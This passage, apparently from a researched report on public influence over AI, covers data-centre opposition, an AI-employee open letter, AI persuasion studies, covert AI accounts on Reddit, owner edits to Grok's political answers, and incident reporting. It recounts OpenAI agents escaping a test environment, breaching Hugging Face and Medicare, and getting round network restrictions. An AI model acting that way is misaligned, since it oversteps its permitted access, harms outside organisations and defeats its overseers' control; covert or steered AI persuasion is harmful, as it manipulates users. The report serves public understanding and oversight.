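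| Organisation | Period | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | Not given |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |
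| Carbon Direct | January 2024 to May 2026 | Delayed or cancelled | 46 | $170 billion |
| Relae | July to September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

The figures differ too much to treat any one of them as the true total. Data Center Watch found more projects in three months than Carbon Direct found in 29 months. For the third quarter of 2026, Heatmap Pro's estimate of about $130 billion is twice Relae's. Part of the difference comes from what each counts as stopped or delayed. Jefferson Public Radio says that towns "stopped the construction" of $130 billion of infrastructure in early 2026, but that figure includes delayed projects, which may still go ahead.

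The methods have other weaknesses. According to Exponent (2025), Data Center Watch used language models and human analysts to compile its first report, and its funder, 10a Labs, works for AI companies. All three organisations sell data or advice to people who worry about this kind of risk. Only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap considers its own dollar total an undercount. But announced values can also overstate the loss, because a developer that loses one site may build on another. The effect of protest is also hard to separate from the effects of electricity shortages, financing trouble and ordinary zoning problems.

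Relae's smallest count gives the most detail about how projects ended. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects, seven by formal denial and four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Relae found seven stopped projects in the same quarter of 2025, so even on a cautious count the campaigns are winning more often.

Data Center Watch counted 396 active groups opposing data centres at the end of 2025 and 833 by March 2026, though better detection could account for some of the increase. By the end of June the count had risen only to 843. Many of these groups organise on Facebook, whose owner, Meta, is one of the biggest builders of data centres. Owning Facebook has evidently not allowed Meta to prevent the campaigns.

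Carbon Direct's *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* found that the communities that successfully opposed data centers resembled average America and were not mostly wealthy suburbs. Their most common complaint was secrecy, including non-disclosure agreements. Offers of local benefits late in the process consistently failed to win people over. Residents seem to have wanted a say in the decision more than better compensation. Developers have suggested that outside money or bused-in protesters are behind some of the opposition, while others attribute it to ordinary reluctance to live beside anything large and noisy. Both explanations may be true in places.

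On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Several measures cap only facilities that draw more than about 25 megawatts, and some pause approvals for as little as 180 days. The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun* therefore overstates the result by treating it as a rejection of data centres in all but one case.

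Residents also lose. Fortune reports that people in Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later. State law often protects projects that already have approval, so a town that organises late may be unable to stop them. Meanwhile, Data Center Frontier's *CBRE*, an article on figures from the property company CBRE, reports that data-centre capacity under construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, up 24.8%.

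### Employees and "Pacing the Frontier"

The people who build frontier AI are far fewer than the residents near data centres, and employers find them much harder to replace. On 28 July 2026 some of them published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

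The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signers worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

The employees asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The tools would allow one if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

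The letter addressed a problem that no single company's employees could solve, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to rivals. In a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI responded that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that the company hoped to contribute to government-led work. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said much the same on a podcast. These statements of support constrain a company far less than a commitment to stop at a particular point would.

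The letter is also hard to describe as workers organising against their employers, because some of the employers signed it. The signatures show that people in competing firms can agree in public on a sensitive subject, but not that staff could impose a slowdown that executives opposed. The signers asked the government to act and did not threaten to withhold their work.

An earlier letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", is a better test of that. In it, almost a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist the Pentagon's pressure to loosen limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were said to be negotiating for the arrangement that Anthropic had refused. Google's staff had more success in 2018, when about 4,000 signed a letter against Project Maven, a programme that used AI to analyse drone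 footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees over protests against a contract with Israel, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise on weapons.

### Land and scarce skills

The campaigns against data centres have a better chance of lasting than their critics suggest. Olson's theory predicts that local groups will be easiest to sustain if they join a federation, and this has begun to happen. Statewide and national organisations have joined the local ones, and campaigners held 142 protests in 42 states over a single weekend in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Some towns now act before any developer arrives. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium without having received a proposal (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). People who have learned to find documents, fill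 a council chamber and write a ballot measure can use those skills in other campaigns.

Their leverage, however, comes mainly from land. A company that needs a town's permission has to listen to the town, and companies are looking for sites where they need less local permission. ABI Research (2026), a consultancy, expects large training clusters to move to remote campuses with their own power, to federal land and to countries such as Canada and the Gulf states. It expects most of the 70 gigawatts already under construction in the United States to go ahead, but considers the 276 gigawatts still in planning to be at much greater risk. The firm sells advice on the subject, but the incentive it describes is real. Moving abroad takes time and makes companies dependent on foreign governments, so towns could keep some leverage for years.

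Local victories may also weaken competition. National Law Review points out that when new sites become harder to get approved, existing data centres face fewer rivals and can charge more. ABI Research expects investment to consolidate around hyperscalers and other rich developers that can pay for their own power stations and grid upgrades. Residents could therefore win many local fights while the largest firms' share of AI compute grew. To prevent this, residents would also need to influence who may own the compute and how it may be used, which zoning law does not cover.

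AI researchers have leverage because few other people have their skills, and they can use it without owning land or winning an election. In 2023, the threat of mass resignations was enough to make OpenAI's board reverse a decision. But "Pacing the Frontier" asked governments to prepare for the automation of its signers' own work. If that work is automated, their employers would have less reason to worry about a future letter from the same people.

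## Can citizens still reason together when a few firms supply their information?

The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" could agree on a letter because they saw in their own jobs how quickly AI research was changing. Most people cannot see directly what technology companies do. They depend on journalists, search engines and, increasingly, AI assistants, and the companies they might want to question own some of the largest of these channels.

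### What public reasoning depends on

Besides shared facts, deliberation needs a variety of sources, so that one source's mistakes don't become everybody's. People also need to hear objections to their own views and know what the powerful are doing. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes how false content, personalised feeds and biased systems can weaken the shared information that democratic discussion depends on.

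AI assistants could leave citizens with fewer facts in common by getting the news wrong. In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked about 3,000 AI assistants' answers to news questions for the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Newer models may do better, but an assistant's mistake is harder to correct than a newspaper's because each user gets an answer that nobody else sees. The decisions of firms' owners also affect what people read. Tech Policy Press recounts that Mark Zuckerberg linked Meta's looser speech rules of early 2025 to the American election, although Meta's decisions affect users around the world.

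An assistant also reduces variety when it turns many sources into one answer. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google where an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% where none did. News organisations lose readers and income when fewer people click through. A local reporter is often the only outsider who sits through a council meeting or reads a court file, so if news organisations cut reporters, the public could lose track of what companies and governments do even if nobody hid anything. Companies can also withhold information, for instance about accidents with their own AI.

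Chatbots can shield people from objections by agreeing with them. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using AI in public deliberation, reviews experiments in which agreeable chatbots left users with more extreme and more certain opinions. Users considered these chatbots unbiased but noticed bias in ones that disagreed with them, although both kinds were equally slanted.

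### Many people, one adviser

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed why independent judgement is valuable. Suppose 1,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 55% chance of getting it right. If they judge independently, their mistakes mostly cancel out, and the majority is right about 99.9% of the time. If they all follow one adviser that is right 55% of the time, the majority is right only as often as the adviser.

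Partial reliance also makes the majority less accurate. If 100 of the 1,001 follow the adviser and the rest decide for themselves, the majority is right about 72% of the time, because the other 901 usually fail to outvote them when the adviser is wrong. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Real voters already share newspapers, parties and friends, so they have less independence to lose than the voters in this example.

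Experiments on writing find that AI makes people's work more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write very short stories and gave some of them ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas more highly on average, but those stories resembled one another more. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave AI writing suggestions to people in India and the United States, and the Indian participants' writing became more American in style.

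Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Those who used the assistant took its side more often, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. There is much weaker evidence that chatbots have made a whole population's political opinions more alike. Enríquez and colleagues say that AI can make people's preferences more uniform, but they cite other studies and did not test this themselves.

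### AI against expert persuaders

The strongest evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

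The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The best performers could win £1,000. Every group of humans changed people's minds, but AI was more persuasive than any of them.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
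| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won by saying more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it was held to human length and speed. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner got wrong (a correlation of 0.05). This is a worse sign for deliberation than AI's lead, because a public that cannot filter out false claims depends on whoever builds and instructs the AI.

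In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers each asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026 and got new ratings from 2,782 of them, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. All the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not apply to people who ignore political messages or who would rather ask a friend.

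### Assistants with a slant

Hackenburg and colleagues told their AI systems to persuade, but most people consult an assistant for help or information. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to that ordinary use in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They had 1,523 Americans consider proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, and most of the participants first chatted with a model for three minutes. The researchers called a model *steered* if they had told it to argue for a side in its system prompt, a hidden text that the model receives before the user's first message.

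Models instructed to argue for one side made people 10.6 percentage points more likely to end up on that side. Models without such instructions had no detectable effect, even though the researchers had picked them for their political leanings. This is reassuring about the ordinary lean of chatbots, but deliberate instructions are worrying because a developer can change a system prompt for all its users in minutes. The study recorded opinions only once, right after the chat, so it cannot show how long the effect lasted.

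Two smaller studies suggest that users have little defence against biased chatbots. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that slanted chatbots moved Democrats towards either liberal or conservative positions on unfamiliar topics. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people discussed American defence spending with a chatbot that secretly favoured raising or cutting it. They mostly treated it as a neutral aide, and their views shifted. Knowing more about AI gave them modest protection, but recognising the bias did not.

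Developers can also give a model a political lean without intending to. Aldahoul and colleagues compared three families of models before and after the stage of training that turns a raw text predictor into a helpful chatbot. The raw models' answers to survey questions were mostly near the political centre, while the finished models answered much more like strong Democrats.

### From a conversation to an electorate

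A large effect in a study can still mean a small effect on a country. Roughly,

average shift = r × e × d

where r is the share of the population that has the conversation, e is its immediate effect and d is the fraction that lasts. Suppose a campaign got 5% of voters to spend 14 minutes with a persuasive AI. With the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, average opinion would move by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points out of 100, and by only 0.1 points several months later. An assistant that half the population used would match that lasting shift with a lasting effect of 0.2 points per user. Reach may therefore matter more than eloquence, and the owner of a popular assistant has far more of it than a campaign does.

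Research on elections gives good reason to doubt that persuasion is easy. Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns, and their best estimate was that advertising and canvassing had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Other studies that Aldahoul and colleagues cite found that an average advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points when measured immediately afterwards. In 2020 researchers replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds of thousands of consenting users with chronological ones, and three months later found no significant change in political attitudes or polarisation.

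Long exposure to one slanted source can have more effect. Fox News reached some American towns' cable systems before others, which let the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that its arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. An assistant could resemble Fox News more than an advertisement, because people return to it daily. It could also have less influence than either, since most questions people ask it have nothing to do with politics. No study has yet followed users of a slanted assistant through an election campaign to see how they voted.

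### Grok in 2025

Grok, the assistant built into Elon Musk's social network X, shows how directly an owner can change an AI assistant's political answers. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Its developer, xAI, blamed an employee and removed the instruction. On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed within hours. The next day, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to publish its prompts.

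In June, Musk complained that Grok repeated what the established media said. In early July, xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies, and users again noticed at once. xAI deleted posts and withdrew the instruction that day. It later apologised for an update that it said had been active for 16 hours.

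Another change the same week drew much less attention. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was naming low birth rates instead. The New York Times later put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. It found that by 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. The newspaper didn't publish these findings until September, and no scandal forced xAI to make a correction.

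Musk did control the answers, but clumsily. Aldahoul and colleagues put hundreds of real users' political questions to a later version, Grok 4.1, and used other AI models to classify the replies. These models rated 20.4% of the replies as liberal and 13.4% as conservative, although they often disagreed with one another. Nobody has measured whether any of these changes affected users' opinions.

### Why a slight bias is hard to catch

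Users caught Grok's worst failures because a single screenshot was enough to prove them. A slight bias shows up only across many answers. Suppose an unbiased assistant would favour a company's side in half of its answers on some subject. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d from that half, at the usual 5% level of significance, a tester needs about

n = 1.96 / d²

answers. If the assistant favours the company 70% of the time, d is 0.2 and 49 answers are enough. If it does so 52% of the time, d is 0.02 and the tester needs 4,900.

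A researcher with a computer can ask an assistant 4,900 questions about one subject in an afternoon, which no ordinary user does. Deciding what an unbiased assistant would have answered is harder, since people disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about politics. The assistant may also answer testers differently from users whose past conversations it has stored. Propaganda on a poster or a television channel is the same for everyone, so opponents can record it and reply. People also tend to notice bias by comparing what they have heard with what others have heard, which fails if everyone asked the same assistant.

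Even on a busy public forum, people can fail to notice covert AI accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments over four months, and some tailored arguments to a user's inferred age, ethnicity or politics. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment ended.

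Once someone finds bias in an assistant, publicizing it can reduce the assistant's influence. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, some of whom first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The warning made ChatGPT less persuasive. But ChatGPT was instructed to stay truthful and was arguing for positions that most economists hold, so a politician could use a similar warning to discredit an assistant that was right.

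### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help people deliberate. The best-tested example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested with 5,734 participants in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members of a small group each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many possible group statements. A second model used each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts, and the system counted these predicted rankings as votes. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves, criticised the winner and voted again on revised versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

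Participants rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, a modest advantage. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) adds that the first statements weighed majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, while the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. These results measure how much people liked the statements and how far they converged, but a group can converge on something false, and the machine does not check facts.

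The rule for combining people's scores can change which statement wins. Suppose five people score one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 5. A rule that maximises total satisfaction chooses the first statement, by 37 points to 33. A rule that protects the least satisfied person chooses the second. An earlier version of the machine used both kinds of rule. Tessler and colleagues see an explicit rule as an advantage because people can inspect and change it. Choosing the rule is also a political decision that somebody has to make before the discussion starts.

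### Who would own the mediator?

Enríquez and colleagues argue for deliberation on a much larger scale. A citizens' assembly usually has 50 to 200 members and needs trained staff, whereas software can summarise thousands of contributions at little extra cost per person. They cite an experiment in which AI suggested politer wording during political arguments and improved mutual understanding without changing anyone's policy views. In another experiment, by Enríquez, a chatbot that only asked people to explain their reasoning made extreme positions less common. They also cite evidence that AI summaries under-represent minority opinions and change with the order in which contributions arrive. They accept that the evidence covers only parts of the process, in carefully designed settings, and does not show that such systems already work reliably in general use.

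Some people prefer AI that finds agreement among statements participants have written to AI that writes the agreement itself, as the Habermas Machine does. Pol.is, an open-source platform, takes the first approach: participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software shows which ones people from opposing groups support. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a deeper objection from the theorist Volpe, who argues that a system designed to produce consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. AI may also deter many people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they already distrusted AI.

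The owner of a mediator could influence a discussion by choosing the question, the participants, the model or the counting rule. Google has no obvious stake in a debate on the voting age, but it would be a poor host for one on taxing AI companies or limiting data centres. Enríquez and colleagues want open-source platforms that communities can inspect and run themselves, including deliberation.io, which Pei helped to develop. Open code solves only part of the problem, because a town that runs such a platform on a rented commercial model still gets any slant that model has, and the supplier can change the model during the debate.

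Larger deliberations may also increase people's reliance on AI. An AI mediator can read thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. If one company supplied both the representatives and the mediator, the same error could distort both what citizens appeared to want and the compromise the system reached for them.

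## Can public institutions still change the direction of AI?

Even citizens who agree on what they want from AI need institutions that can act on it. Correcting course takes four steps: someone detects a problem, the public learns about it, a body with authority decides what to do, and someone enforces the decision. The whole process takes

T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄

where the terms are the times needed for detection, disclosure, decision and enforcement. If a harm becomes irreversible after a time H, the correction works only if T is shorter than H. A process that takes two years can deal with a problem that builds up over ten, but not with one that does its damage in a week. Speeding up one step also helps very little if another takes far longer.

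In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission, which tested detection and disclosure in practice. Two of these cases have unusually complete timelines.

### Who knew about the breaches, and when

The agents' main attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, lasted from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and that OpenAI's on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July and said the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Neither did OpenAI,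 which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its agents were to blame and admitted this publicly on 21 July, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

The breach of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, happened earlier but became public much later. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* follows the response through emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff saw the message the next day, confirmed the weakness on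 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Agents get in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns its agents did it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Authorities learn of it | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10–11 September, from OpenAI |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | Not applicable | 19 September |
| Public learns of it | 16 July (OpenAI's role, 21 July) | Late September |

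The public heard about the Hugging Face attack within days because Hugging Face noticed it. News of the Medicare breach took more than three months to reach the public because Services Australia had not detected it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack, so Hugging Face's detection of its own breach helped expose the one at Services Australia.

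Part of the delay was on the government's side. Nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the prime minister's office hearing of the breach. An official at Services Australia also planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without the government's consent. An audit covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after learning of them. OpenAI told Services Australia about 29 days after recording the incident. Kwon apologised and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first.

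OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed breaches by their models. These counts depend on companies searching their own records, which outsiders cannot search. In its first statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI (2026) promised a review overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and later brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which left out the decision of 27 June. OpenAI did publish that decision itself, along with other embarrassing facts, so its account was more than public relations.

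OpenAI also ordered the pauses that followed. In August it announced it had suspended some training for two weeks, and it delayed its next model, Astra, until September. Later in September, after an agent got round network restrictions, it paused work on its most capable models and shelved the October release of a successor to Astra. Anthropic suspended some of its training and testing for several weeks. The pauses delayed both companies' work and probably reduced their revenue, which suggests they took the incidents seriously. But the companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and neither needed a regulator's approval.

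### Why the law may not have required a report

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack may not have qualified as one. The three laws share a definition with four categories, three of which require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

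The attack arguably met some of these conditions, but the last is hard to meet when nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. California's government said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular, because officials often need detailed information to judge whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous, and a report is supposed to provide that information. Even a mandatory report needs little more than a date and a short summary.

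Older and more general powers have produced more pressure. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and a group of states jointly demanded information from the company, as described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sent its own subpoena in the autumn, but in November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, complained that the company still had not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Officials can use a subpoena to obtain facts that a company would rather keep private, but they first need to know there is something to ask about.

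### What the public wants and what legislatures pass

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Opinion has not softened since. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their vote. That figure probably overstates how much AI mattered, because people readily agree that a subject is important when a pollster names it. Days before the election, HR NEWS (2026) noted in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that voters did not yet rank AI high among the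 issues that decided their votes.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 (12%) became law. Many state AI laws cover narrow subjects such as deepfakes. Congress has acted against sexual deepfakes but has passed no general law on frontier AI.

This gap is large enough, and has lasted long enough, to make the industry's influence worth examining, but it does not prove that someone has blocked the public's will. Voters who want safer AI may have no opinion on whether that requires audits, licences or lawsuits, and legislators who agree on the aim can still disagree about the method.

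### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects, spent more than $24 million that year. Personal access can matter more than either sum. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Huang resigned in November 2026 and how the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied its directors. Huang's lobbying did not necessarily cause the change in chip policy, since the government also stood to receive a share of the sales. The change may not last, because the leaders of both parties in the House now support adding chip restrictions to the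 annual defence bill.

Rival AI developers and their backers paid for much of the campaigning on both sides of the fight over AI regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light federal rules, raised $125 million from donors who included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, a network that wants stricter oversight, got half of its first $80 million from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

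Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive direct contest in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a state legislator, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs". The attacks may have caused his defeat, but he had nearly twice as much AI money on his side and might have lost without any spending from either group.

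In the November midterms, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future supported won, with two races still uncalled at the time of NDTV Profit's count. Public First supported 17 candidates, and 10 won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, one of the architects of Colorado's AI law. These win rates are almost no evidence of what the money achieved. If a donor picked 48 candidates who each already had a 90% chance of winning, about 43 would win without the donor's help. Leading the Future put most of its money into candidates who were likely to win, and it lost most of its competitive races.

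A national swing toward Democrats makes the results still harder to interpret. The party won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. Republican senator Darline Graham had more than $4 million in support from groups tied to Leading the Future but lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points. Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where they lost nearly every statewide race (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). Some of these candidates may have lost because of their association with technology money, but many would have lost anyway.

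Better evidence comes from a 1994 study by the economist Steven Levitt of House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Comparing these races helps control for differences in the candidates' personal appeal. Levitt found that an extra $100,000 in spending, in 1990 dollars, gained a candidate less than a third of a percentage point of the vote. Money probably matters more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot go by party. Leading the Future concentrated on primaries for much the same reason, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

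Political spending can also influence people it doesn't target. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide not to introduce a bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, thinks the spending was meant to intimidate legislators in this way. Nobody can measure this effect from election results, since a bill that is never introduced leaves no record.

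### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on how it could happen in American AI policy. The experts worried mostly about a lack of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals over others.

Fifteen of the 17 experts interviewed mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials treat as urgent. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned academic capture, in which researchers come to depend on industry for money or data. Nine mentioned information management, in which companies control what officials get to know. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned officials' deference to the industry's prestige. Their impressions suggest where capture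 might occur but don't measure how much it has changed policy.

Information management is easy to see in the 2026 cases, because officials knew mainly what OpenAI told them. California's SB 53 accepts this to some extent. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check it. Few people have the expertise to check it, and companies want to hire them too. Since working on the report, one contributor has moved to Anthropic, another to the California agency that receives SB 53's incident reports, and an adviser to OpenAI. Such moves can make officials friendlier to a future employer, but they can also bring knowledge into government, so they are not in themselves evidence of capture.

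A company can also support regulation for self-interested reasons. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. That charge is less convincing because SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, not small competitors. In 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It now wants SB 53 amended to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The amendment would cover the kind of failure OpenAI has just had, so the company's interest and the public's may coincide here.

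AI laws sometimes pass despite industry opposition. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May 2026 after the industry group CCIA asked him to veto it. This suggests that companies have a great deal of influence over American AI policy but do not control it.

### The federal attempt to override state laws

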